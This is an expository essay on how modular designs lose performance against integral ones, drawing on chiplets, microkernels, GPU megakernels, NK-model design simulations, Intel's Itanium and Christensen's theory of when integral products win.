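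A much larger gap separates standard-cell chips from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which their owners can rewire after manufacture by loading new settings. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, found that FPGAs needed about 35 times the area for ordinary logic, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times the dynamic power, which is the power used in switching. Most of an FPGA's extra area holds switches and the memory for their settings, so the gap comes mainly from leaving the connections undecided. It isn't a penalty for modularity, because standard-cell chips are modular too. The area gap narrowed to 18 times when the FPGAs included fixed blocks for common jobs such as multiplication.

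### Splitting a processor into chiplets

A factory prints many copies of a chip on a wafer of silicon, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Designers can put a large processor on one die or split it among several smaller dies, called chiplets, that share a package.

AMD's first EPYC server processor had 32 cores on four identical chiplets. In a 2021 paper quoted by The Next Platform, a trade publication, AMD engineers led by Samuel Naffziger compared it with a hypothetical version on one die. The four chiplets measured 213 mm² each, or 852 mm² in total, about 10% more than the 777 mm² the single die would have measured. Some of the extra silicon was for the links between chiplets. AMD still estimated that the four chiplets cost 59% as much as the single die would have.

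They cost less because one defect can ruin a whole die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. Loh and Swaminathan, in *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, give the textbook formula for yield, the share of dies that work:

Yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defects per unit area × die area)ᴺ

N depends on the manufacturing process. If N is 1 and there are 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 39% of the large dies work, compared with 70% of the chiplets. Each working processor then uses 1,985 mm² of silicon as a single die and 1,215 mm² as chiplets. The chiplet version therefore needs 61% as much silicon, which happens to be close to AMD's figure.

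The saving depends on testing each chiplet before assembly. If AMD assembled four untested chiplets, all four would work only 24% of the time (0.70⁴), a lower yield than the single die's.

The penalty comes from the links between dies. Loh and Swaminathan, who also work at AMD, write that data moving between dies has less bandwidth, takes longer and uses more energy than data moving within one. The power a link needs rises with its traffic. If a link used two trillionths of a joule per bit, carrying 100 gigabytes per second would take 1.6 watts and carrying 1,200 would take about 19.

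Mallya, Strikos and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analysis of Chiplet-Based Systems*, used simulations to estimate how splitting a processor into chiplets affects its speed. They found that chiplet processors cost about 55% as much to make as single-die ones but may lose over a third of the performance, because a core often has to wait for data to arrive from memory attached to another chiplet. At a loss of exactly one third, the chiplet processor would deliver about 21% more performance per unit of manufacturing cost (0.667 ÷ 0.55 = 1.21).

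A typical buyer would probably see a smaller loss. To keep the simulations manageable, Mallya and colleagues modelled chiplets a quarter of the usual size. They also made the caches small so that programs would use the memory more, and chose the general-purpose programs that used it most heavily. Some of their design choices recovered part of the lost speed.

The largest processors may have no integral equivalent to compare them with. Chip-making equipment can't normally print a die bigger than about 800 to 900 mm², so a processor that needs more silicon has to consist of several dies. *CATCH* (2025), which describes a tool for estimating chiplet costs, notes that splitting a small die improves yield less than splitting a large one, and that advanced packaging adds expense. AMD (2024) warns that packaging problems can lower the yield of the finished product even when the individual chiplets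 have high yields.

Separate dies can also use different manufacturing processes. In the second-generation EPYC, AMD made the processor cores with an expensive 7-nanometre process and put the memory controllers and external connections on a 12-nanometre die, because those circuits hardly shrink with a finer process.

The links between dies have improved too. Ordinary wiring in the package carries a few tens of gigabytes per second between two dies. A silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring that sits under the dies, allows hundreds. AMD used one to give a 2020 accelerator 1,200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD can now also fuse one die directly onto another, which it did to triple a processor's largest cache without reducing the cache's bandwidth.

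Better links don't make up for a module that fits poorly with the parts around it. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) describes an abandoned plan for a supercomputer chip that would have reused the input-output die from a server processor. The positions of that die's connections would have forced the two graphics sections far apart. Data from the fast memory would have had to cross two links to reach the ordinary processor cores, and several of the die's 12 links would have connected to nothing. For the later MI300A, AMD kept the processor-core chiplet from its servers but modified it for direct bonding, which made the design less modular but faster than if the chiplet had been reused unchanged.

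### Crossing a boundary inside an operating system

The kernel of an operating system is the part with full control of the hardware. In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, the file system, memory manager and device drivers all run inside the kernel and communicate through ordinary function calls. A microkernel keeps only a small core in the kernel and runs the other services as separate programs, so that a faulty driver can't corrupt the rest of the system.

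That protection makes each request slower. When an application on a microkernel reads a file, the core has to stop the application, switch the processor to the file system's area of memory, start the file system, and later switch back to the application. If the file system needs the memory manager, the core repeats these steps. Each switch also pushes useful data out of the processor's caches, so the next few instructions run slowly.

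Early microkernels were notorious for losing performance at the boundaries between modules. Mach, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1980s, had slow, elaborate message passing. Jochen Liedtke designed L4 in the 1990s to do as little as possible each time a message crossed a boundary. In 1997, Hermann Härtig and colleagues ran Linux as a separate program on L4 and on a kernel derived from Mach. On L4, its maximum throughput was 5% lower than that of ordinary Linux, and on the Mach-derived kernel it was about 35% lower. Both systems ran Linux on top, so most of the difference came from the kernel underneath and how it handled the boundary.

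HongMeng, a microkernel from the Chinese company Huawei, runs on tens of millions of routers, cars and phones. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that when every service was kept separate, the system averaged 600 crossings between components per second on routers, 7,000 in vehicles and 41,000 on smartphones. The architecture worked well on routers, but the more frequent crossings made it too slow for phones.

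Much of the slowdown on phones came from interactions between the file system and the memory manager. When a program uses part of a file that isn't yet in its memory, both services are needed to fetch it. Chen and colleagues measured how many processor cycles this took in different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cycles | Compared with Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Separate services | 7,092 | 2.07 times |
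| Merged, but with separate records of cached files | 5,290 | 1.54 times |
| Merged, with shared records | 3,785 | 1.10 times |
| Linux | 3,432 | 1.00 |

Merging the services turned the crossing into a function call, which removed 49% of the difference from Linux. Sharing the records removed another 41%, which came from duplicated bookkeeping and would have remained even with a faster crossing. Merging the services also cut their memory use from 190 to 120 megabytes, but a fault in the file system can now corrupt the memory manager.

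Huawei also created a middle option, in which services run inside the kernel's memory but the hardware keeps them out of each other's data. A crossing between two such services takes about half as long as one between fully separate programs. Huawei uses this option for trusted services that need speed, and fully separates code written outside the company, including most drivers.

With these compromises, applications on HongMeng phones start 17% faster than on Linux, and typical tasks need 19% fewer instructions. Creating a new process still takes about four times as long in a benchmark, because several services have to take part. HongMeng's developers made the comparison themselves, and some of the improvement comes from their scheduling rules, which have little to do with modularity. However, Huawei had already tuned their version of Linux for earlier products, so it was a strong baseline.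 The results show that a partly modular system can match a monolithic one on a phone, but they don't show that a system can be fully separated without losing performance.

### Merging routines on a graphics processor

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires a long series of operations. Usually, each operation or small group of operations runs on the graphics processor as a separate routine, called a kernel. A megakernel merges many of these routines into one.

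Separate routines have a simple interface. Each one finishes and leaves its results in main memory before the next starts and reads them. Intermediate results therefore make a round trip through main memory after every operation (Jaber, *AutoMegaKernel*, 2026). Merging a few neighbouring routines reduces the number of launches, but the merged groups still exchange data through main memory (*Ada-MK*, 2026).

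When the processor serves only one user, these intermediate results are small and most of the traffic consists of the model's parameters, so idle time is the larger waste. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) identified three sources of idle time in a small model, Llama-1B. First, all the processor's units have to wait for the slowest one before the next routine can begin. Second, launching a routine takes 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 with Nvidia's method for replaying a recorded sequence of launches. Third, a routine usually can't start loading its parameters until it is running, although the parameters never depend on the previous routine's result.

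They estimate the effect on a model with 2.48 gigabytes of parameters. An Nvidia H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the model takes at least 740 microseconds. The model runs seven routines in each of its 16 layers, and losing five microseconds per routine adds another 560 microseconds. That reduces the maximum from about 1,350 passes per second to 770.

Spector and colleagues merged the whole pass into one routine, which used 78% of the available memory bandwidth. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, used at most 50%. The merged version ran almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang. It still passed intermediate results through main memory, although merging the routines let other work overlap with these transfers. On a newer processor, the B200, the transfers took 250 of the 600 microseconds in each pass.

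That demonstration used a tiny model and a single user. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a complete server for a model that uses 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On an H100, memory bandwidth limits the model to about 470 tokens per second for one user. vLLM, which uses separate routines, reached 185, and Cohere's merged routine reached 292, or 1.58 times as many. In full tests with up to eight simultaneous requests, the speedup fell to between 1.25 and 1.41 times, partly because Cohere still used ordinary routines to read the prompts.

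The gain shrinks when each operation has more work to do. With eight requests, the merged routine was 1.32 times as fast as vLLM on real text, where requests often need the same parts of the model. It was 1.14 times as fast when Cohere spread the requests evenly across the parts, because the processor then had more work and spent a smaller share of its time waiting.

Merging routines also couples them. The boundaries between separate routines ensure that each one's inputs are ready before it starts, but Cohere's programmers had to use counters to ensure this in the merged program. A task that updates a counter the wrong number of times can make the whole program freeze much later. One plausible task order gave correct results but ran 19% slower with a single request, and Cohere cannot fully explain why some orders are faster. The source code remains fairly modular, since every operation follows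 the same calling convention. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a compiler that merges routines automatically. The merged programs run 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as existing systems.

One big routine isn't always best. Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan (2026), in *One Megakernel is Not Enough*, tested three models at several batch sizes, meaning the number of requests the processor handles together. The fastest design had anywhere from zero to four merged routines. For one speech model, these were the times before the first audio was ready:

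| Batch size | Separate routines | One merged routine | Three merged routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 ms | 32.7 ms | 27.5 ms |
| 64 | 221.5 ms | 61.0 ms | 47.4 ms |

At a batch size of 32, the design with three merged routines was 4.05 times as fast as separate routines. Some of that speedup comes from new code and from running two stages at the same time, so the figure overstates how much the boundaries between routines slow the software.

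Three routines ran faster than one because all the stages in a merged routine have to share the same settings. The single routine ran every stage with groups of 512 threads, although one stage worked better with 256. The boundaries in the three-routine design let each stage use settings that suited it. Chatterjee and colleagues also compared two designs that differed only in whether a similar boundary separated the first stage. The run times were within 0.5% of each other, so that boundary had almost no effect on speed.

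With a second speech model, four merged routines were fastest up to a batch size of 32, but ordinary separate routines were fastest at 48 and 64. Merging saved 15.9 milliseconds at a batch size of 16 but only 0.65 at 64, while the fixed overhead of running the merged routines stayed at about one millisecond. Chatterjee and colleagues work at Nvidia, which sells the processors, but their result doesn't favor any one programming method.

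The benefit also depends on how efficient the ordinary boundary already is. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes a prototype that merged 11 operations on an Apple chip. Apple's software already spreads most of the overhead of launching routines over many operations, so merging could save little. This was one exploratory test of one model, and other designs might do better.

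### Work done between crossings

A simple formula describes much of the pattern in these cases. If a module works for a time w between crossings, and each crossing adds a delay c, then:

Share of time lost = c ÷ (w + c)

Spector and colleagues estimate that each routine does about 6.6 microseconds of useful work and loses another five to delay, so the processor wastes 43% of its time. If each routine did ten times as much work, the loss would fall to 7%. Halving the delay instead would reduce it to 27%.

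HongMeng's crossings happen every 24 microseconds on an average phone and every 1.7 milliseconds on a router. If each took half a microsecond, the phone would lose 2% of one processor core's time and the router 0.03%. But crossings bunch together, so people can notice delays that these averages don't show. With the services separate, phones spent 16% of application startup time fetching parts of files that weren't in memory.

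The formula covers only waiting, so it leaves out HongMeng's duplicate records, the longer wires in the custom version of Toshiba's unit, and the energy chiplets use to move data. It also assumes that modules don't compete for the same hardware. Chatterjee and colleagues found that giving one routine more of the processor made it 2.2% faster on its own, but made the pair 30.3% slower when the other routine was a conventional one. Both routines had clear interfaces, but neither interface showed that their speed depended on how they shared the processor.

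Better interfaces reduce c, as L4 did for operating systems, but faster hardware reduces w. When Spector and colleagues moved from the H100 to the faster B200, their lead over vLLM grew from almost 2.5 times to over 3.5, although their lead over SGLang stayed a little above 1.5. The same interface can therefore have little effect on performance on one generation of hardware and a large effect on the next.

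A designer who knows which boundaries between modules are crossed most often can remove just those and keep the rest. Huawei merged the file system and memory manager on phones but kept every service separate in cars, where security matters more and crossings are about a sixth as frequent as on phones.

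## Does dividing up the design problem lead to worse designs?

Dividing up the design work can lead designers to miss the best product, even if that product is modular. Huawei's engineers knew how much the boundary between the file system and the memory manager slowed a phone because they measured versions with and without it. Designers who work on one module at a time may never try the better version. This problem is separate from heavy joints and slow crossings between modules, which make the finished modular product perform worse.

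### Two watchmakers and a safe

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to argue for dividing up complex tasks. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. An interruption undoes only the assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

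Simon assumed a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of MIT teaching notes, corrects the arithmetic. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of k parts is:

Steps = [(1 ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ − 1] ÷ p

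Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish one watch. Hora needs 1,174 steps for all 111 of his small assemblies, so he is 1,973 times as fast.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. If the chance of an interruption falls to one in 1,000, he is only 1.5 times as fast as Tempus by the same formula. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because he makes 1,000 joins and Hora makes 1,110.

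The watchmakers assemble a design they already know. Opening a safe with ten dials, Simon's other example, is closer to designing something new. Each dial has 100 settings, so a burglar who tries combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one in about 500 attempts.

The clicks help because the correct setting of one dial doesn't depend on the other nine. In a product with coupled parts, the best version of one part may depend on the versions chosen for the others.

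### A trap with two modules

Suppose a product has a battery and a motor, and each comes in a low-voltage version (0) and a high-voltage version (1). A mismatched pair works badly, and the high-voltage pair works best.

| Battery | Motor | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |

A designer who starts with the low-voltage pair and changes one module at a time will keep that pair, because changing either module alone lowers performance from 5 to 3. A designer who changes both together finds the pair that scores 8. Both pairs have the same two modules and the same kind of connection between them, so the first designer loses three points entirely because of searching one module at a time.

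Two teams working at the same time can do even worse. Suppose the product starts with a low-voltage battery and a high-voltage motor, which scores 3. The battery team calculates that a high-voltage battery would raise the score to 8, and the motor team calculates that a low-voltage motor would raise it to 5. If both teams make their changes, the parts are still mismatched and the score is still 3. Each team now has a reason to change back, and they could keep switching indefinitely.

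Clark and Baldwin's argument about the option value of modules assumes this problem away.

### The NK model

Researchers usually study larger versions of this problem with the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. A design consists of N choices, usually with two options each. Each choice's contribution to performance depends on the option selected and on K of the other choices. For each contribution, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of options across these K + 1 choices. The design's performance is the average of the N contributions. The battery and motor example has N = 2 and K = 1, although its scores are on a different scale.

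If K is zero, the better option for each choice doesn't depend on the other choices, so a designer who improves one choice at a time always reaches the best design. If K is N − 1, changing any choice changes every contribution. Ten such choices give 1,024 possible designs, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one choice. A design has a one in 11 chance of beating all ten neighbours, so about 93 designs are "local peaks" that no single change can improve, and only one of these is the best design.

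### Too many modules and too few

In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) used a version of this model to study what happens when designers put the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. Their simulated product had 30 choices in five natural modules of six. Choices within a module strongly affected each other, and a few weaker links joined the modules. The designers didn't know this structure, so they divided the choices into equal groups by guesswork.

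Each group had its own team. In every period, each team picked one of its choices at random and switched it if doing so would improve the team's own module, without checking the effect on the rest of the product. All the teams did this at once. Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Number of modules | Changes considered per period | Average performance after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
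| 1 | 1 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 3 | Not significantly different from five modules |
| 5 (the natural structure) | 5 | 0.680 |
| 6 | 6 | Not significantly different from five modules |
| 10 | 10 | Significantly lower than five modules |
| 15 | 15 | Significantly lower than five modules |
| 30 | 30 | Between 0.565 and 0.575 |

With 30 modules, the teams considered 3,000 changes in 100 periods, six times as many as with five modules, but got the worst result. Performance stopped improving after about ten periods and then fluctuated because the teams, like the battery and motor teams, kept undoing the benefits of each other's changes.

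The single team, by contrast, considered only one change per period, and it rejected more changes because it could see more of their side effects. It improved slowly but steadily. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of the right structure should prefer too few modules to too many.

They then let ten firms copy modules from each other. When firms could only copy, too many modules worked better than too few, because copying a large module is likely to bring in some bad choices along with the good ones. When firms also made their own changes, five modules again did best, at 0.718. Designs with 15 or 30 modules hardly improved on their starting point, because a team's own changes and the copied modules tended to undo each other.

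In this last experiment, Ethiraj and Levinthal estimated that each module too many reduced performance by 0.0075 and each module too few by 0.0059. These rates are fairly close, and much of the asymmetry between the two mistakes arises because a designer can have at most four modules too few but up to 25 too many. At those rates, four too few would reduce performance by about 0.02, and 25 too many by about 0.19. The result is therefore strong evidence against extreme division, but weaker evidence for choosing four modules over six.

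### Intel's Itanium

Ethiraj and Levinthal's real-world example is Itanium, a processor for large computers that Intel developed with Hewlett-Packard. They quote a 2001 press account of the first version, code-named Merced, which was designed by a team of up to 500 people. The team split into groups that each worked on one module without knowing exactly how the modules would fit together.

In mid-1996 the team put the modules together in a plan of the chip for the first time and found the chip was too big to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, but these kept growing as engineers filled in the details. Intel eventually solved the problem by switching to a manufacturing process with smaller transistors and wires, which delayed the project by a few months.

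The next problem was timing. The slowest signals limit the speed of the whole chip, so engineers made small changes to speed them up. Many of these changes disrupted the timing of signals in other modules, and the designers of those modules then had to rework them. A change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people.

Size and speed are both aspects of what Ulrich calls global performance, so no group could tell from its own module whether the chip would fit or run fast enough.

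The Itanium chip took a decade and an estimated $5 billion to reach the market, according to *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* in the New York Times (Markoff and Lohr, 2002). Intel had planned to release it in late 1997 but didn't until 2001, and it performed worse than Intel's own Pentium processors.

The way Intel divided the work clearly contributed to the delay, but it may not explain the poor performance. Itanium was a completely new design, and the veteran computer designer Gordon Bell told the newspaper that it combined too many new ideas. Five hundred people could not have worked as a single group, so Intel's realistic alternatives were probably to divide the work differently or to put rough versions of the modules together much earlier.

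### Quick improvements and lock-in

Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, reached a more favorable view of excess modularity. They simulated a problem with 40 choices, whose natural modules had five choices each. Three groups of 100 designers started from the same design, but one group used modules of one choice, another used modules of five, and the third used modules of ten. At each step, a designer picked a module, changed one or more of the choices in it, and kept the change if the whole product improved.

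After 10,000 steps, every designer with five-choice modules had found the best possible design, and nobody else had. Those who changed one choice at a time were stuck on local peaks. Those with ten-choice modules were still improving, but slowly, because they had many more combinations to try.

However, the designers with single-choice modules were well ahead at the start, so Brusoni and colleagues added competition. Every 50 steps, they removed the 20 designers with the worst products and replaced them with newcomers who used the same module size as the most successful designers. The single-choice designers took over the population before the others had time to catch up, although their method could not reach the best design.

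This result differs from Ethiraj and Levinthal's, where the smallest modules did worst, because the designers in the two models make different mistakes. Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams all act at once and judge each change by its effect on their own module, so they can make the product worse. Brusoni and colleagues' designers work on one module at a time and judge the whole product. They never make it worse, but they get stuck when an improvement requires changing two modules at once. Testing the whole product after each change would keep Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams from making it worse, but it wouldn't help Brusoni and colleagues' designers when they get stuck.

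A designer can sometimes escape a local peak without abandoning modules. In a smaller example with three choices, a designer who starts at 001 and makes one change at a time moves to 011 and then to 010, the second-best of the eight designs. Brusoni and colleagues show that the designer can reach the best design, 100, by putting the first two choices in one module and leaving the third separate.

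They also tested what happens when conditions change so fast that a good design can suddenly become a bad one. Designers who could change everything at once did better than those who changed one choice at a time, even though people often recommend modularity for uncertain conditions. A large random change to a bad design has a good chance of improving it a lot, while a small change can improve it only a little.

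This result depends on the questionable assumption that designers don't work on modules in parallel. The first version of the test had 1,000 completely independent choices, and the modular designers could change only one of them before conditions changed again. If 1,000 teams had worked in parallel, as in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, each could have picked its better option, and together they would have reached the best design in one step. The test leaves out this parallel work, which is what makes modules attractive, and so compares small changes with large ones.

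Brusoni and colleagues also describe real jet engine makers. Rolls-Royce's three-shaft engine has three compressors, each with its own turbine, so each can run at its best speed. This makes it more modular than rival two-shaft engines. Rolls-Royce increased the thrust of the same basic architecture from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds, a factor of 2.7. The thrust of Pratt & Whitney's JT9D and General Electric's CF6 grew by factors of only 1.3 and 1.6, and both companies then had to develop new engine families.

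Hard disks are an example of lock-in. Their makers relied on separate suppliers for many components, which worked well until a new type of magnetic head required a different architecture. Fujitsu managed the change better than its competitors because it had kept researching the whole drive, including components it didn't make. Companies that know only their own module may struggle to recognize when the boundaries between modules need to move.

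### Setting the interfaces first

In both simulations, designers divide up the choices but never agree on an interface. *Optimal modularity* (Frenken and Mendritzki, 2011) adds interface standards to the NK model. A standard, such as a voltage, has no value of its own but affects how well the modules work. Once the designers fix the standards, separate teams can find the best version of each module without affecting the other modules. The designers repeat this for every possible set of standards and keep the best result.

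Frenken and Mendritzki assumed one standard per module. With N two-option choices and M modules, the number of rounds of testing is:

Rounds = 2^(N ÷ M) × 2^M

The first term is the number of versions of one module, which all the teams can test in parallel. The second is the number of possible sets of standards. For a product with 16 choices, the formula gives these results:

| Modules | Choices per module | Rounds of testing |
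|---|---|---|
| 1 (no standards) | 16 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 |
| 8 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 1 | 131,072 |

Design is fastest with four modules, and in general the best number of modules is the square root of N. Design is slower with sixteen modules than with none, because the designers have to consider so many combinations of standards.

A large product can also have modules inside modules. Frenken and Mendritzki found that too many levels of modules slow the search much less than too few. For 100 choices, their formula gives about a million rounds with two levels, 6,000 with five and 59,000 with ten. With no modules, it gives a 31-digit number. They conclude that over-modularising is safer than under-modularising, which is the opposite of Ethiraj and Levinthal's advice.

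The disagreement comes mostly from the models' different assumptions about coordination. In Frenken and Mendritzki's model, designers agree on the standards first, and their modules match the real dependences between choices, so the only drawback of an extra boundary is the time it takes. When designers in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model add an extra boundary, they usually separate choices that they don't know depend on each other. Which advice is better for a real project depends on how well its engineers understand the product. Merced's engineers evidently didn't know enough about how their modules would interact.

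Frenken and Mendritzki measured how long it takes to find the best modular design, and acknowledge that this design will usually be worse than the best design without modules. A designer who doesn't use modules chooses from more combinations, and the best of 65,536 random scores tends to be higher than the best of 256. Frenken and Mendritzki expect this difference to become negligible in very large products. But the standards in their model weigh nothing and cause no delay, so the physical losses at real interfaces would add to this difference.

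### Changing the boundaries during the search

Engineers often choose the modules first and then design interfaces to connect them. Topcu and Szajnfarber's *Navigating the Golden Triangle* (2024) uses an abstract simulation to compare this sequence with choosing modules and interfaces together. Choosing them together produced better performance, and the advantage was greater when cost and schedule also counted.

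Choosing modules before considering the interfaces between them can lead to a worse design. Suppose one way of grouping the parts leaves three links between modules and another leaves four. An engineer who chooses the modules first will probably prefer three links. But if each of the three needs an interface that adds 4 kg, and each of the four needs one that adds only 2 kg, the interfaces add 12 kg to the first product and only 8 kg to the second.

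Woodard and Clemons (2014) went further in *Managing Complexity Through Selective Decoupling* by letting designers change the architecture throughout the search. The designers start with a tightly coupled product and improve it one choice at a time until they get stuck. They then remove or restore one dependence and try again, keeping the new architecture if it leads to a better product.

When a designer removes a dependence, the model replaces two possible contributions with their average. For the battery and motor, this would be like adding a voltage converter so that the battery works equally well with either motor. The low-voltage battery would then score 4, the average of 5 and 3, and the high-voltage battery 5.5, the average of 3 and 8. The converter rules out the best score of 8, but a designer who was stuck at 5 can now reach 5.5 by changing only the battery.

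The designer might then remove the converter. The high-voltage battery is already in place, so only the motor may still need to change, and the product can reach 8. The converter has temporarily helped the designer find a product that works better without it.

Woodard and Clemons saw similar patterns in preliminary simulations with ten fully coupled choices. Changing one choice at a time produced an average score of 0.572. When designers could also change the architecture, the average rose to 0.811, slightly above the score of the best design under the original architecture. Designers mostly removed dependences, but 19 of the 100 runs ended with more coupling than they started with.

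These gains are probably overstated. Removing a dependence has no drawbacks in the model, whereas a real converter adds weight and wastes some energy. Designers also get many more attempts when they can change the architecture, since a product with ten choices has 90 dependences they can try adding or removing.

Apple's Macintosh followed a similar path over a much longer time. Processors in 1984 were so weak that Apple had to link the first Macintosh's hardware and software closely to display graphics. As processors improved, Apple removed many of these links and moved towards a more conventional modular architecture, adopting Intel processors in 2006. Woodard and Clemons note that Apple also kept adding dependencies, such as those for its high-resolution displays.

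### Designers who can search much more

None of these simulations includes a designer that can test millions of designs, such as an AI design generator, so any conclusion about one is an inference from the models. Experiments with evolved circuits offer more direct evidence.

In the models, extra capacity seems to help integral search more than modular search. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's first experiment, the single team scored 0.663 after 100 periods and the five teams scored 0.680. By period 1,000 the single team had reached 0.685, while the five teams had levelled off at 0.680. The final difference is tiny, and they don't report whether it is statistically significant, but the single team had at least caught up. More time would not have helped the 30 teams, which kept cycling through designs, or Brusoni and colleagues' single-choice designers, who were stuck.

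Dividing up the problem is still necessary with greater capacity, because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of choices. A computer that tests a million designs per second can check every combination of 30 two-option choices in 18 minutes. For 100 choices, a computer a million times faster would need about 40 billion years. A computer 1,000 times faster can exhaustively search only about ten more choices in the same time. Clever methods can skip most combinations, but a designer with more capacity will probably still divide a large product into modules, though larger ones.

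The designer also needs a fast and accurate way to test the whole product. Simulating a circuit may take seconds, but more computing power does little to speed up a flight test. If a simulation leaves out heat or vibration, a broader search may find designs that score well only because those effects are missing.

A rule that products must be modular doesn't have to restrict how designers search for a design. A designer can change the battery and the motor together and still deliver two modules with a clear interface. This avoids the performance lost by searching for each module's design separately, but the product still loses whatever performance the interface takes up.

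The same interface can therefore help one designer and hold back another. In the battery example, a designer who changes one module at a time gets stuck at 5 without the converter and reaches 5.5 with it. A designer who can test every combination reaches 8 without the converter. If a rule requires the converter, the first designer gains half a point and the second loses 2.5.

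## When does the lost performance decide the outcome?

How much a loss of performance matters depends on how much the product's buyers or users value that performance, so the same 10% loss can be trivial in one setting and cause the product to fail in another.

### Thresholds, proportional gains and contests

Sometimes a product only has to reach a threshold. Suppose a rescue drone must fly 100 km to be of any use. If an integral drone has a range of 110 km, a modular one with 10% less range falls short at 99 km. If the integral drone can fly 150 km, the modular one can still fly 135 km, which is more than enough. A 10% loss is harmless as long as the integral design exceeds the threshold by at least about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

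In other cases the benefit rises in proportion to performance. If modular lorries each carry 10% less, a haulage company has to make 11% more trips to move the same freight. The company can compare the expense of those trips with what it saves on repairs, and may well choose the modular lorry.

In a race, a battle or a bid for a single contract, the winner takes everything, and a 10% loss in performance is most dangerous when luck plays little part. Suppose an integral product averages 100 points and a modular one 90, and each product's results follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the modular product still wins 36% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 it wins 8% of the time, and with 2 it wins about once in 5,000 contests.

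Many products have all three payoffs. An airliner must meet a threshold, because it has to reach its destination with fuel in reserve. It also burns fuel on every flight, so the airline gains in proportion to the aircraft's efficiency. And if the aircraft's manufacturer picks a single engine supplier, the other engine makers sell nothing for that aircraft.

### When products fall short of what users need

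Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002) set out the best-known theory of when integral products win. They argue in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability* that making a product's parts in-house gives a company the greatest advantage when the products on sale fall short of what customers need, and tends to be a disadvantage when products already do more than customers need.

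The paper is about companies, but its argument depends on product architecture. While customers want more performance than anyone can supply, they will pay for each improvement, and a company that designs all the parts together can deliver the most performance. Once customers have enough, they stop paying for more, and companies that assemble standard modules can compete on price, convenience and speed to market. Both kinds of company can survive in one industry, with integrated firms serving the most demanding customers and specialists serving the rest.

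A modest performance loss might matter only for a few years, as an invented example shows. Suppose users need 100 points of performance and their needs grow by 5% a year. The best integral product scores 80 and improves by 15% a year, and a modular version is always 10% behind. For the first 2.5 years neither product meets users' needs, so the integral one has the advantage because it performs better. From then until 3.6 years, only the integral product is good enough, and after that both are.

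Personal computers are a standard example. According to The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, minicomputers, which were not modular, lost their customers once networked PCs performed well enough. Customers would no longer pay a premium for performance they didn't need. But PCs were also cheaper to sell, so performance was not the only reason customers switched.

Data on 173 computer systems integration firms also fit the theory. Firms whose customers demanded high performance or reliability tended to stay more integrated, even when they had adopted an industry-standard modular architecture. These data compare different firms at one time, so they can't show whether firms split up as their customers' needs are met.

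Evidence from the car industry gives weaker support. Jacobs, Vickery and Droge (2007), in *The Effects of Product Modularity on Competitive Performance*, surveyed the automotive sector and found that greater product modularity was associated with better cost, quality, flexibility and cycle time. The theory would predict this if most drivers already have as much performance as they need. But none of the four measures is a physical quantity like weight or fuel consumption, so a modular car could do well on all of them and still be heavier than an integral one.

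Christensen and colleagues derived their model deductively, so cases like the PC illustrate it more than they test it. The model is also easy to apply in hindsight, because if an integral product wins, one can always say that customers must have been under-served. A fairer test would be to establish beforehand whether customers still pay noticeably more for better performance, and then see which architecture wins.

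Critics have attacked both halves of the theory. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* (2013) that consumers, unlike corporate buyers, value qualities that are hard to measure and that a product can hardly have too much of, such as ease of use. His main example was the iPhone, an integrated product that kept its high price long after cheaper phones could do most of the same things. If Thompson is right, in some markets extra performance never becomes worthless.

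Miraglia (2014) argues in *Systems Architectures and Innovation* that a system can be both modular and integral at once, along different dimensions. He objects to the idea that products move along a single line from integral to modular, and calls it "fundamentally wrong" to treat the two as mutually exclusive. On this view, a maker might respond to demanding customers by integrating one function and leaving the rest modular, as Framework did with its desktop's memory.

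The theory also covers what happens after modular products win. The "dissipation of differentiability" in the paper's title refers to products becoming harder to tell apart. Press and Geipel (2010) studied this in *Vanishing hands* with a version of the NK model. In one setting, independent makers each improve a module and then combine it with other makers' modules. In the other, a single firm makes each product, and its departments always work together.

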